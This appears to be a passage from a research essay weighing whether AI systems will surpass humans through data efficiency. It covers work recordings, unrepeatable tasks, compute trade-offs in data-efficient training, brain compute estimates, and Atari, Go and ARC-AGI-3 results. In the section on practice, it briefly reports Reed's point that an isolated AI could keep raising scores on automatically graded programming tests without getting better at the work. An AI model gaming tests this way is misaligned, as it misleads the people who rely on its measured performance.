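If a typical worker has 20 years' experience, the recordings contain about 17 times as much. A machine with human data efficiency would have X = 17 in that occupation, well below the X = 100 of the best surgeon in the earlier example. Recording 6,000 people would raise X to 100, which is feasible in a large occupation. But some jobs are done by only one person, and Forethought expects an AI to learn those more slowly, by shadowing that person like an apprentice.

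The 4-month recording period is a more serious limitation than the number of workers, because the recordings can't include any consequence that takes longer than that to appear. If people make decisions at a steady rate and each result takes a month to appear, the recordings include the results of decisions from the first 3 months, or 75% of the total.

| Time until the result appears | Share of results in 4 months of recordings | Share of results within a 40-year career |
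|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 month | 75% | Over 99% |
| 3 months | 25% | 99% |
| 1 year | None | 98% |
| 10 years | None | 75% |

Recording more workers wouldn't change the middle column. Recording a million people for 4 months would capture 333,000 years of work, but if an architect chose a roof design that starts to leak after five winters, the recordings would end years before the leak, so the machine couldn't learn from it.

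Older records can fill part of this gap. A hospital's files may link an operation in 2010 to the patient's health in 2020, although they rarely contain everything the surgeon saw and considered. A machine can also imitate experienced workers and pick up some of what they learned from consequences they saw years ago. That may be enough to match the workers, but to surpass them, the machine would have to identify which of their habits are mistakes. The human-quality ceiling is hardest to get past where mistakes take years to show, because the recordings don't contain that information.

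Such recordings may also be of limited use. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, is sceptical of them in the article. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the institute GovAI, considers a more ambitious version in the same article, in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains their work. He expects the first attempt to fail and the delays to add up to several years.

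McIntyre's objection is about current learning methods, while Forethought's example assumes a learner that can use messy data as people do. Apprentices learn from watching unstructured work, but they also ask questions and try things themselves, which they couldn't do with only a recording.

### Tasks that can't be rerun

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that the trial-and-error training that made models good at programming requires tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if developers can run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that starts from the same state and behaves the same way each time. He uses this to explain why AIs improved more slowly at operating websites than at programming. It is easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying out the same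 checkout page.

Developers can solve this problem for websites by building replicas of common sites and applications, and Patel expects fast progress once AIs can write accurate replicas themselves. He sees no such solution for building a company, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. These take months or years, and nobody can repeat them with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered.

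Suppose a campaign tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A statistician would need about 1,600 races with the tactic and 1,600 without it to detect this reliably from wins and losses alone. A simulator might run all 3,200 in an afternoon, but the United States holds only about 35 Senate races every two years, so observing that many real ones would take roughly 180 years.

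Good politicians learn from conversations, polls and the reaction to each speech as well as from election results, and these contain far more information than the final result. A machine with human data efficiency could do the same, so it might become a good strategist after a few campaigns. If its copies advised one candidate in each of the 470 or so congressional races every two years, it might gain a hundred times the experience of a busy human strategist. That is an advantage, but far less than 100,000 times, and some of the lessons would be out of date by the next election.

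Competition reduces the advantage further. In the conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questions whether an AI could be good at running companies in any absolute sense, because success depends on having an edge over rivals. If every company can use the same AI, it gives none of them an edge. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, replies that people without AI could still become uncompetitive. Her point is the relevant one for comparing machines with people, because an AI can be better than every human manager even if it gives a company no edge over rivals that use the same AI.

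Some experiments are too expensive to repeat. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, compares software with space probes. Engineers release imperfect software and fix it later, but they check a probe very carefully before launch and fit as many experiments into it as they can. The page argues that a superhuman reasoner would similarly learn more from every slow or costly test. That may be true, but it assumes the machine already learns better than people from scarce data. A machine that learned only as well as people would need about as many probes as they do.

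### Techniques nobody has written about

The paradigm tax is the difficulty of mastering a technique that has no body of human writing behind it. It affects even AI research, where a developer can run experiments all day, because a new technique starts out with very little data. Forethought distinguishes discovering an idea from mastering it, noting that physicists now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917, after decades of textbooks, exercises and applications.

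Suppose a researcher needs 20 documents to master a technique, and an AI with a thousandth of their data efficiency needs 20,000. The AI has millions of documents about the Transformer network, but for a technique it invented last week, it has only its own report and a few test programs. These are a good part of what the researcher needs, but a tiny fraction of what the AI needs. The AI could write the rest itself, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text.

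A company can avoid this handicap by staying with familiar techniques, but that also slows progress because it rules out promising ideas. It can instead invest in learning methods that need fewer examples. Forethought says in its summary that each new paradigm will bring the same handicap, but argues in the body of the essay that the handicap ends once AIs can master ideas missing from human writing. The later claim seems right if data efficiency reaches the human level, because the AI in the example would then need only 20 documents.

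New techniques are also a problem for the argument that machines would surpass people by getting more data. A machine with human-level data efficiency wouldn't need more examples than a person to learn a technique. But when a technique is a week old, nobody has a large collection of examples, so the machine would start with no more data than a human colleague. Any advantage would have to come from running more experiments with the technique, which is much easier in AI research than in surgery.

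### Speed limits on learning from the world

Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect slow progress. In their essay on AI as a "normal technology", they contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Better driving also lets a car collect more realistic data, which improves its driving further. But this process took over two decades, because companies couldn't safely put many more cars on the road in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even stricter limits where AI tries to go beyond existing human knowledge. Testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people, and societies won't let AI do that on a large scale.

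The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, responds to this passage in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so any speed limit on learning to drive must allow at least that pace, and that self-driving cars took longer because they learned inefficiently. The group concludes that poor data efficiency caused the decades-long loops, and it sees no reason to assume that AIs won't improve on this. It thinks the same applies to social science, because a sufficiently efficient learner could extract useful knowledge from ChatGPT's conversations, which numbered a few hundred million a day at the time.

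The reply is persuasive for driving. Even if a teenager draws on sixteen years of earlier experience, a machine that learned to drive as efficiently would need far fewer trips on public roads, so the public would have to tolerate far fewer of its mistakes.

For drugs and policies, efficiency solves only part of the problem. Suppose each trial takes five years and depends on the results of the one before. A learner that needs two trials instead of ten finishes in 10 years instead of 50, which supports the AI Futures Project's view. But no improvement in learning can produce the result of a five-year trial in one year, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's. Unlike the teenager, who learns from twenty hours of practice, people have no quick way to learn a drug's long-term effects, so a machine with human-level efficiency would need the same slow trials that they do.

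The hundreds of millions of conversations contain a great deal about what people want and believe, but no information about the actual effects of a policy that no government has tried. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan told Cotra that it would count against his view if training in games carried over to open-ended work, or if simulations became realistic enough to replace real-world training. He also distinguishes a shortage of data from the harm errors cause. Mistakes do little harm when an AI writes research reports, but an AI that shops for its user spends real money, so a field can have plenty of data and still allow few attempts.

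### Practice that exists only in the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) takes the case against learning in isolation furthest, arguing that AIs get good at what they practise and that AI companies have no data to practise on for most work. In the simple model, X = e × D, greater efficiency (e) can't help if the amount of relevant data (D) is zero.

Reed argues that most of the writing about these tasks describes the work without recording how anyone did it. Programming is unusual because the text of a program is the work itself. He compares the text available for most other jobs to chess commentary, which would be a poor substitute for games in training AlphaZero. His example is the board game *Dominion*, which has plenty of strategy advice online. The language model Claude writes convincingly about the game but doesn't play it very well.

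Reed argues that simulation won't fill the gap, because AIs without access to the real task can't tell whether they are improving. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular programming test. An isolated AI could keep raising its score on such tests without getting better at the work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the source of the essay's title, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks markets are even harder to simulate, because what customers will pay for isn't settled until they choose.

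Forethought mainly answers that learning methods carry over between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the method behind AlphaZero can learn both. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah but also works for medicine and physics. A company could therefore develop an efficient learning method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as accounting software or an online game, and confirm it on a few real jobs. Reed doubts that AIs could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems. Digital tasks vary widely, but nearly all give quick results and allow another try, so a method could pass every test and still be poor at learning from slow or ambiguous results.

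Reed's argument is strongest against the idea that an AI could become superhuman at everything inside a data centre and only then enter the economy. It is weaker against the supply version, because an efficient learner can start with no data, as a new employee does, and collect it on the job. Reed expects superintelligence to come from AIs deployed this way. If customers won't share their data, he thinks AI companies may take over whole industries one at a time and generate the data themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about speed. Forethought guesses that AIs would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion, whereas Reed expects collecting the data to be slow, laborious and expensive.

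### The same efficiency in different fields

A machine with human data efficiency would therefore be far ahead of people in some fields and roughly level with them in others.

| Field | Machine's data relative to one person's | Likely result with human-level efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Almost unlimited practice with quick checks | Superhuman depth |
| Accountancy, with shared records | About a thousand careers a year from 10,000 copies | Expert skill, and much better handling of rare problems |
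| Election campaigns | Perhaps a hundred times | Better than most strategists, with rapidly ageing lessons |
| A technique invented last week | About the same | As quick to learn as a good colleague |
| An ancient language with few surviving texts | The same | As good as a scholar, unless other knowledge helps |

Whether the ordering version holds also depends on the field. It can hold where data is plentiful, but where data is scarce, machines can't make up for slow learning with more data, so they need close to human efficiency just to match people. Patel draws this conclusion about most of the skills a general AI would need.

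A field can also go from having little data to having a lot. If ten thousand copies of an AI start designing school curricula today, none of them will know for ten years how well its pupils turned out. Then ten thousand results will arrive at about the same time, more than any human designer could collect in a lifetime. The machine's advantage in such a field is delayed by about as long as the results take to appear, but waiting doesn't help with problems that occur only once.

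## What data efficiency costs in compute

Even where data is plentiful, a developer has to pay for the computation needed to learn from it. If learning from one example takes c operations, a budget of C operations covers C/c examples. A machine's effective experience (e × D) therefore can't exceed

X = e × C/c

Suppose a method makes a learner ten times as data-efficient but needs a hundred times as much computation per example. If compute is the limit, the method cuts X to a tenth. If data is the limit, it raises X tenfold, because the developer has enough compute to process every example. The supply version therefore holds only if methods raise e by a larger factor than they raise c, or if compute budgets are so large that c hardly matters.

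Compute is also growing much faster than text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3%. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how much less data a model needs when it is trained with more compute.

### Repeating the same text

The simplest method is to train on the same text for several full passes, called epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for about four epochs is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. Four epochs also take four times as much computation as one, so e and c rise together and the developer gains only if text is scarce.

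Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated text with new text in models of up to 361 million parameters. In the second epoch, a token was worth 87% to 102% of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs in shorter training runs and after about ten in the longest.

Beyond a certain point, repeating the training text raises a model's loss. With 500 million tokens of text, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest loss at 5.3 epochs and 164 million parameters. It predicts a higher loss if the developer uses more compute, whether for a larger model or for more epochs. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models also reach that point after fewer epochs. In a separate test, with every model trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters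 to 4 for one with 2 billion.

Qin and colleagues likewise predict that models much larger than 3 billion parameters should make fewer than four passes. The two teams disagree about whether having more text per parameter makes repetition work better or worse, but neither finds anything close to a thousandfold saving.

### Training many models on one text

Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving in data is an estimate for unlimited compute. The best combination they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. Each use of the five models takes five times as much compute as using one. To avoid most of that extra compute, they had a group of eight small models generate text, then trained one small model on that text and the original. That single model kept 83% of the group's improvement.

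The data saving was larger when Kim and colleagues taught mathematics to a pretrained model. Eight copies, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, together scored slightly higher than a single model trained in the standard way on 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report how many passes over the training data such savings take. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on just 100 million tokens. Their method, q0, saves a copy of a model every two passes and trains each copy partly to match the predictions of the one before. It then combines the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that improve the combined predictions on new text. The last column of the table is the number of passes divided by the data saving. If ordinary training makes one pass with a model of the same size, this is roughly how many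 times as much compute the method needs to reach the same performance.

| Method | Passes over the text | Data saving | Passes divided by saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 10-fold | 26 |
| q0 | 56 | 10-fold | 6 |
| q0 | 256 | 12-fold | 21 |
| q0 | 960 | 12.9-fold | 74 |

A developer with ten times as much text would do better to train on it once. Going from 256 passes to 960 almost quadruples the compute but improves the data saving by only 8%. However, q0 matched the older method's result with less than a quarter of the passes, so the compute needed for this kind of data efficiency is falling substantially.

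Training time can be a limit even when compute isn't. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that the best result with unlimited compute can require far too many sequential training steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so more chips can't simply run all the steps at once.

### Using a larger model

Larger models learn more from each token. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares the human brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in leading models. Patel argues that this difference in size can't explain human data efficiency, because even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data.

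His claim follows from the scaling law. With a fixed amount of compute, a model can be 1% larger only if it trains on about 1% less data. At the best balance, this exchange leaves the loss unchanged, which means that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The error from limited size is therefore b/a times the error from limited data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, b/a is 0.84, so the two errors add up to 1.84 times the data error. An infinitely large model has no size error. It can have 1.84 times the data error and still reach the same loss, so it needs less data by a factor of

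(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.84^(1/0.285) ≈ 8.5

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected exponents give a factor of about 7.1, and Qin and colleagues' give 8.5. The factor can't change much unless the exponent for size, a, is very different. For any value of b, it stays below 2.718^(1/a), which is 19 with Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of a. A thousandfold saving would require a below 0.145, about half the lowest of the three estimates.

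Most of the possible saving comes from the first increases in size, as the same formula shows:

| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.7 times less | 2.7 times more |
| 20 times as many (one per synapse) | 4.5 times less | 4.4 times more |
| 100 times as many | 6 times less | 17 times more |
| 1,000 times as many | 7.3 times less | 140 times more |
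| Infinitely many | 8.5 times less | Infinite |

These figures assume a model with the best balance of size and data for its compute budget. Developers often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model is trained on ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, an infinitely large model could match it with about 1/34 of the data. That saving is still far too small to close a gap of a factor of thousands or more.

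Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The brain's size could still matter if very large networks behave differently under another kind of training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* suggests that brains are networks that have far more parameters than their data seems to justify and that learn in large steps from a small, varied set of experiences. Such a network would perform badly for most of its training and memorize little, but would eventually find a solution that generalizes much better. The scaling law wouldn't describe it, because researchers fitted the law to networks trained in the usual way.

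The essay calls its proposal speculative and suggests testing it on models with trillions of parameters. Kim and colleagues' results offer limited support. When they penalized large weights strongly enough, the error from limited model size fell faster as models grew, with an exponent about three times that in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. So the curve depends on the training method. But they estimate that their standard method would need only 2.29 times as much data to match an infinitely large single model trained this way.

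### Producing more data

Developers can also spend compute on creating new training data. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, the process has three steps:

1. Search a collection for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it.
2. Train a model to write the second document when given the first.
3. Use that model to write new documents inspired by the whole collection, and train a fresh model on the old and new text together.

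Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it doesn't directly teach a model how documents relate to each other. Yang and colleagues tried to capture these relationships with synthetic text. In their largest test, they compared a model trained with synthetic text against one trained 20 times on the same 50 billion tokens, and another with access to up to 20 times as much real text. The synthetic text consistently worked better than repetition, and at best provided about 60% of the benefit of the extra real text on question-answering tests.

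This comparison makes the result look better than it should, for two reasons. Chai and Xiong's formula suggests that repeated text loses half its value after about 11 passes in a training run like this one, so 20 passes were a rather weak baseline. Also, all three models trained on the same number of tokens, but this leaves out the compute used to find the pairs, train the model that writes the text, and generate the text. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it.

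A simpler option is to have a model reword each document. Qin and colleagues found that rewording can help very small models more than repeating the documents does. Their formula predicts that rewording becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, although the largest model they tested had only 600 million.

Training data doesn't have to contain language. Lee and colleagues (2026) used cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step according to a rule about neighbouring cells. Each grid had a different random rule, so a model could predict the next step only by working out the rule from earlier steps. Hoping this would teach a skill useful for reading, they trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 5.7% lower than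 without the patterns. It also learned up to 1.6 times as fast, so the method seemed to save both data and compute.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* and found a similar improvement of 5.4%. The improvement disappeared when they changed the random starting values of the model's token weights, because this helped the ordinary model more. When they gave both methods the same total compute, training on the patterns first never gave a lower loss than using all the compute on text, even when the text was only 100 million tokens and the model had to reread it.

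The patterns did help when they were given extra compute on top of the usual training and text was limited to 50 or 100 million tokens, roughly the amount a child hears. The benefit was gone by a billion tokens. Stern and colleagues also found that models lost what they had learned from the patterns once they began to train on text. With extra compute, this method therefore improves data efficiency slightly, but only when there is very little text.

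### Practising in a world model

World models save data by replacing some real experience with simulated practice. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced in 2025, learned to play the video game *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It first learned to predict how the screen would change after each key press or mouse movement. It then tried out actions inside these predictions and became more likely to choose those that led to predicted rewards.

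Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds, a difficult goal that takes many steps, without playing the actual game during training. It substantially outperformed earlier systems that learned by imitation from 100 times as much data. Its world model learned most of what it could from the full 2,500 hours of gameplay with keyboard and mouse records even when only 100 of those hours included the records.

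But each moment a world model simulates requires another run of a large neural network. Planning and replay in EfficientZero V2, the game-playing program, also add computation for every real move. Running a video game or programming task directly may take less computation than simulating it with a world model. World models are more useful for robots or surgery, where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, provided their predictions are accurate enough to learn from.

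### Gains that save both

Some improvements reduce the data a model needs without adding arithmetic. In their mathematics experiment, Kim and colleagues updated the weights after smaller batches of text. This raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5% with the same 4 billion tokens, nearly half the improvement that the full 73 billion tokens gave. Smaller batches require more steps in sequence, so training may take longer, but the number of operations hardly changes. Such gains therefore raise e and leave c nearly unchanged, as the supply version requires.

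Lower computing costs help the argument just as much, because X depends on e divided by c. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of the leading open model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. Magic's techniques may not reduce the amount of data needed, but if they also worked for a data-efficient learner, a developer could train it on 50 times as much data for the same money.

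Several new companies are looking for much larger gains in data efficiency. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in its first funding round, at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation with a similar aim.

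AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is working on world models that predict a compressed description of what happens next, without irrelevant detail. This could save compute as well as data, since the model wouldn't have to predict every pixel. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that planning with such models is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

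### The cost of an upbringing

The methods described so far all fall well short of human data efficiency, so we can't use them to estimate how much compute it would require. The brain provides a rough estimate. Suppose it performs 10^15 operations a second, or ten for each of its 100 trillion synapses. Over a twenty-year upbringing, or about 630 million seconds, it would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations, only twice the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

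A budget of 10^27 operations would pay for about 1,600 upbringings. This is a reasonable figure for a leading model today. Training 5 trillion parameters, Patel's estimate, on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^27 operations, or less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The uncertainty about the brain matters more than the exact budget:

| Brain's operations per second | Upbringings for 10^26 operations | For 10^27 | For 10^28 |
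|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 16,000 | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10^15 | 160 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 10^17 | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10^18 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 16 |

In the middle case, the brain uses about 3 × 10^15 operations for each of the 200 million tokens a person takes in, a hundred times as many as the 5-trillion-parameter model uses per token in training. Within the compute budget, a machine that learned in the same way could train on 1,600 times a person's data, which is still a large advantage but far less than the 100,000 times assumed in the simple model. Twenty years of work take as much compute as twenty years of childhood, so the budget could cover one career in each of 1,600 occupations, which would give the machine superhuman breadth, or 100 careers in each of 16, which would give it a chance at superhuman depth.

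At 10^18 operations a second, the advantage almost disappears. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says many people take the neuroscience to imply that each synapse is worth at least thousands of parameters, which would support such high figures. But it also calls it hard to believe that GPT-3, with about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, had less than a 100,000th of a person's knowledge or abilities. If that doubt is justified, the brain may use its capacity wastefully, and a machine could match its abilities with far fewer operations.

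This much compute costs less than its size suggests. Magic puts the price of half of GPT-3's training compute at about $500,000, so an upbringing in the middle case would cost around $2 million. The cost hardly matters where data is scarce. If all surviving texts in an ancient language came to 10 million tokens, a machine could study them as intensively as a person does for about $100,000.

It is less clear that one learner could absorb 1,600 upbringings, or 32,000 years of experience, in a reasonable time. To do so in 100 days, the machine would have to run more than 100,000 times as fast as a person or learn from many streams of experience at once. Language models already learn from many texts in parallel. But if children learn quickly because each new word helps them understand the next, a machine that learned everything in parallel would lose some of that benefit.

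Byrnes expects the compute needed to be much lower. He guesses that one gaming GPU, a graphics chip sold to consumers, could run a human-level AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. A powerful gaming GPU performs very roughly 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, twenty years of learning would take a tenth of the compute it takes in the middle case, and 10^27 operations would be enough to repeat those twenty years 16,000 times. He bases the guess mainly on his view of what the brain computes, and less on the brain's data efficiency.

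Most existing methods save data by using more compute, but this is weak evidence against Byrnes's low compute figure, because those methods are variations on ordinary training and he expects a different algorithm. Nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm, so his figure remains a guess about what is possible.

All these estimates leave out the compute needed to discover a method for learning like a person. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, and developers might have to run many failed training runs before one succeeds. But they would have to do that search only once, and could then use the method in every later training run.

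## Which has come first, superhuman ability or human efficiency

The ordering version predicts that machines match people while still learning less efficiently, and we can test it against past AI systems. The record is clearest for game-playing programs, because researchers know how long each one practised. For language models, the best evidence comes from 2026, when they caught up with people at learning unfamiliar puzzle games and solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

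### Atari

Since the early 2010s, researchers have tested learning programs on video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. They usually report scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 1. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) notes that the tester practised each game for about two hours first. A score above 1 therefore means only that a program beats someone fairly new to the game. Papers on Atari often call this superhuman, but the best human players would score much higher than the tester.

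DeepMind's DQN reached roughly human-level play in 2015 after 200 million frames of each game. That is about 925 hours of play, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), or nearly 500 times the human tester's practice. In 2020, Agent57 became the first program to beat the human score on all 57 games in a standard set. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to do so, and introduces MEME, a program that needed 390 million.

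Other researchers have kept practice short and tried to raise the score. In the Atari 100k test, a program gets 400,000 frames (111 minutes) of practice on each of 26 games, about as much as the human tester had. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores of the leading programs under this limit, including Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF.

| Program | Year | Practice per game | Result (tester = 1) |
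|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 925 hours | Roughly human level overall |
| Agent57 | 2020 | Up to 41 years | Above 1 on all 57 games |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 111 minutes | Mean 1.95, median 1.09, above 1 on 14 of 26 games |
| MEME | 2022 | Up to 75 days | Above 1 on all 57 games |
| BBF | 2023 | 111 minutes | Mean 2.25, median 0.92, above 1 on 12 of 26 games |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 111 minutes | Mean 2.43, median 1.29, above 1 on 15 of 26 games |

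The dates fit the claim that superhuman ability comes before human-level data efficiency. Programs first beat the human tester by practising for far longer than the tester did. Later, other programs beat the tester's average score with the same amount of practice. These later results are more impressive because people bring a lifetime of knowledge about objects and gravity to a new game, while the programs start with none.

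Results vary widely between games, which the averages don't show. EfficientZero V2 scored more than 12 times the tester's level in *Breakout* and *Demon Attack*, and these two games account for about 40% of its total. It scored 0 in *Freeway*, where the tester scored about 30, and 100 in *Private Eye*, where the tester scored 69,571. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that no program reaches human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

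Efficiency gains also vary from game to game. MEME needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 to beat the human score in *Road Runner*, and 721 times fewer in *Skiing*. Games like *Private Eye* and *Montezuma's Revenge* were among the last in which each program beat the human score. In these games, a player must do many things right before scoring, so a program may play a huge number of times before it has anything useful to learn from. Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that a program starting from scratch could learn some of these games in two hours.

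### Efficient players with more practice

The supply version predicts that a learner as efficient as a person would far outperform people if it had much more practice. Researchers can test this directly, on a small scale, by continuing to train programs that match the tester after two hours.

Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF and two earlier programs, SPR and SR-SPR, for ten times the usual amount of practice, or about 18 hours per game. The two earlier programs levelled off, and SR-SPR gradually lost its lead over SPR, but BBF kept improving. It matched DQN's final score in under four hours, and by 18 hours it played as well as Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, did after about 370 hours.

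Extra data therefore helped one efficient learner much more than two others, perhaps partly because researchers tune these programs for short practice. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) trained three programs designed for Atari 100k, including SPR, for 30 million frames, 75 times the usual amount. It varied the batch size, the number of remembered moments a program uses for each adjustment of its weights. By two hours of play, batch size had made little difference, but programs with smaller batches kept improving for longer.

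A plateau can therefore come from a setting that engineers can change. This weakens the objection to the supply version that human learning levels off, since engineers can't adjust a person in the same way. But the experiments also show that a method that learns quickly from a little data may not make good use of a lot. Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2's lead over other programs narrows as all of them get more data.

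Less efficient programs have practised for much longer. Kapturowski and colleagues compare results at several amounts of data:

| Program | Frames per game | Games above the human score (of 57) | Median score (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 200 million | 49 | 10.1 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 51 | 20.4 |
| MEME | 200 million | 54 | 8.5 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 57 | 11.9 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57 | 19.3 |

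MuZero's median score doubled with 100 times as much data, although the two results come from different versions of the program. Scores can thus keep rising well beyond the human tester's level, but more slowly than the amount of data. After 20 billion frames, MuZero still scored below the tester on six games. MEME beat the human score on all six with a twentieth as much data, because it builds on Agent57, which gets an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

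So the Atari results give the supply version some support. In these experiments, the programs with roughly human efficiency have had at most 75 times as much practice as a person, and some of them gained little from the extra practice. No one has tested them with anything close to 100,000 times as much.

### Go and StarCraft

Go and StarCraft programs can be compared with human experts. Wang and colleagues describe AlphaGo as the first program to defeat a professional at Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. A professional who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero played roughly 365 times as many.

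AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, first imitated about 18 years of human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. A professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of continuous play, so AlphaStar had over 3,000 times as much.

AlphaZero and AlphaStar both reached expert level while learning far less from each game than people do. AlphaZero is the better example of superhuman ability coming before human efficiency, since it went on to surpass the best people. AlphaStar ranked among the strongest human players, so it was expert but not clearly superhuman.

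These ratios are only rough measures of efficiency. A count of games played leaves out the time a young Go player spends studying with teachers and replaying famous games. AlphaZero's early opponents were copies of itself, so they were beginners too. Its first million games probably contained less useful information about Go than a professional's first thousand.

### What games leave out

Games are a favourable case for the ordering version because a program can practise as often as needed and gets quick, exact feedback. They provide little evidence about work where practice is scarce.

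They also provide little evidence about breadth. Kapturowski and colleagues trained a separate copy of MEME for each game, so no single set of weights could play all 57, whereas a person who learns a second game still knows the first.

EfficientZero's results surprised some people who had expected human-level data efficiency to take decades. One online commenter used them to make a version of the supply argument for long tasks. EfficientZero's two hours of play is about 1,000 clips of seven seconds each. If a professional task took 20,000 hours per example, 1,000 examples would take 20 million hours, or ten million times as much practice. The commenter estimated that a company with $10 billion of hardware could afford this by around 2030, and asked why a program that learns Atari as efficiently as people wouldn't learn the longer task as efficiently too.

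The calculation assumes that 1,000 examples would still be enough if each were ten million times longer. In *Breakout*, a player who misses the ball loses a life within seconds and can tell which movement caused it. A 20,000-hour project involves a huge number of decisions and may end in a single success or failure. A program might need far more than 1,000 projects to learn which decisions mattered, or a better way of learning from each project.

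Another commenter in the same discussion thought EfficientZero did well on data efficiency without having the ability the measure was meant to capture. EfficientZero plans one small step at a time, whereas someone who decides to go shopping plans millions of muscle movements with one thought. If long tasks require that kind of planning, human-level efficiency at Atari is weak evidence of human-level efficiency elsewhere.

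### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

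Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. Successful players typically took about eight minutes. For each level, the designers ranked the people who finished it by how many actions they used, and took a player near the middle as the baseline. If this player used h actions and the AI used a, the AI's score for the level is

(h/a)²

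| AI's actions relative to the baseline | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| The same number | 100% |
| 1.2 times as many | 69% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |

Later levels count more than early ones, and a level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero. An AI that beats the baseline on a level scores slightly more than 100% for it, which can make up for small shortfalls on other levels of the same game.

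In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. Official runs stop after five times the number of actions a human takes, so any level a model finished would have earned about 4% or more. The low scores therefore mean that models finished hardly any levels, not that they finished them slowly.

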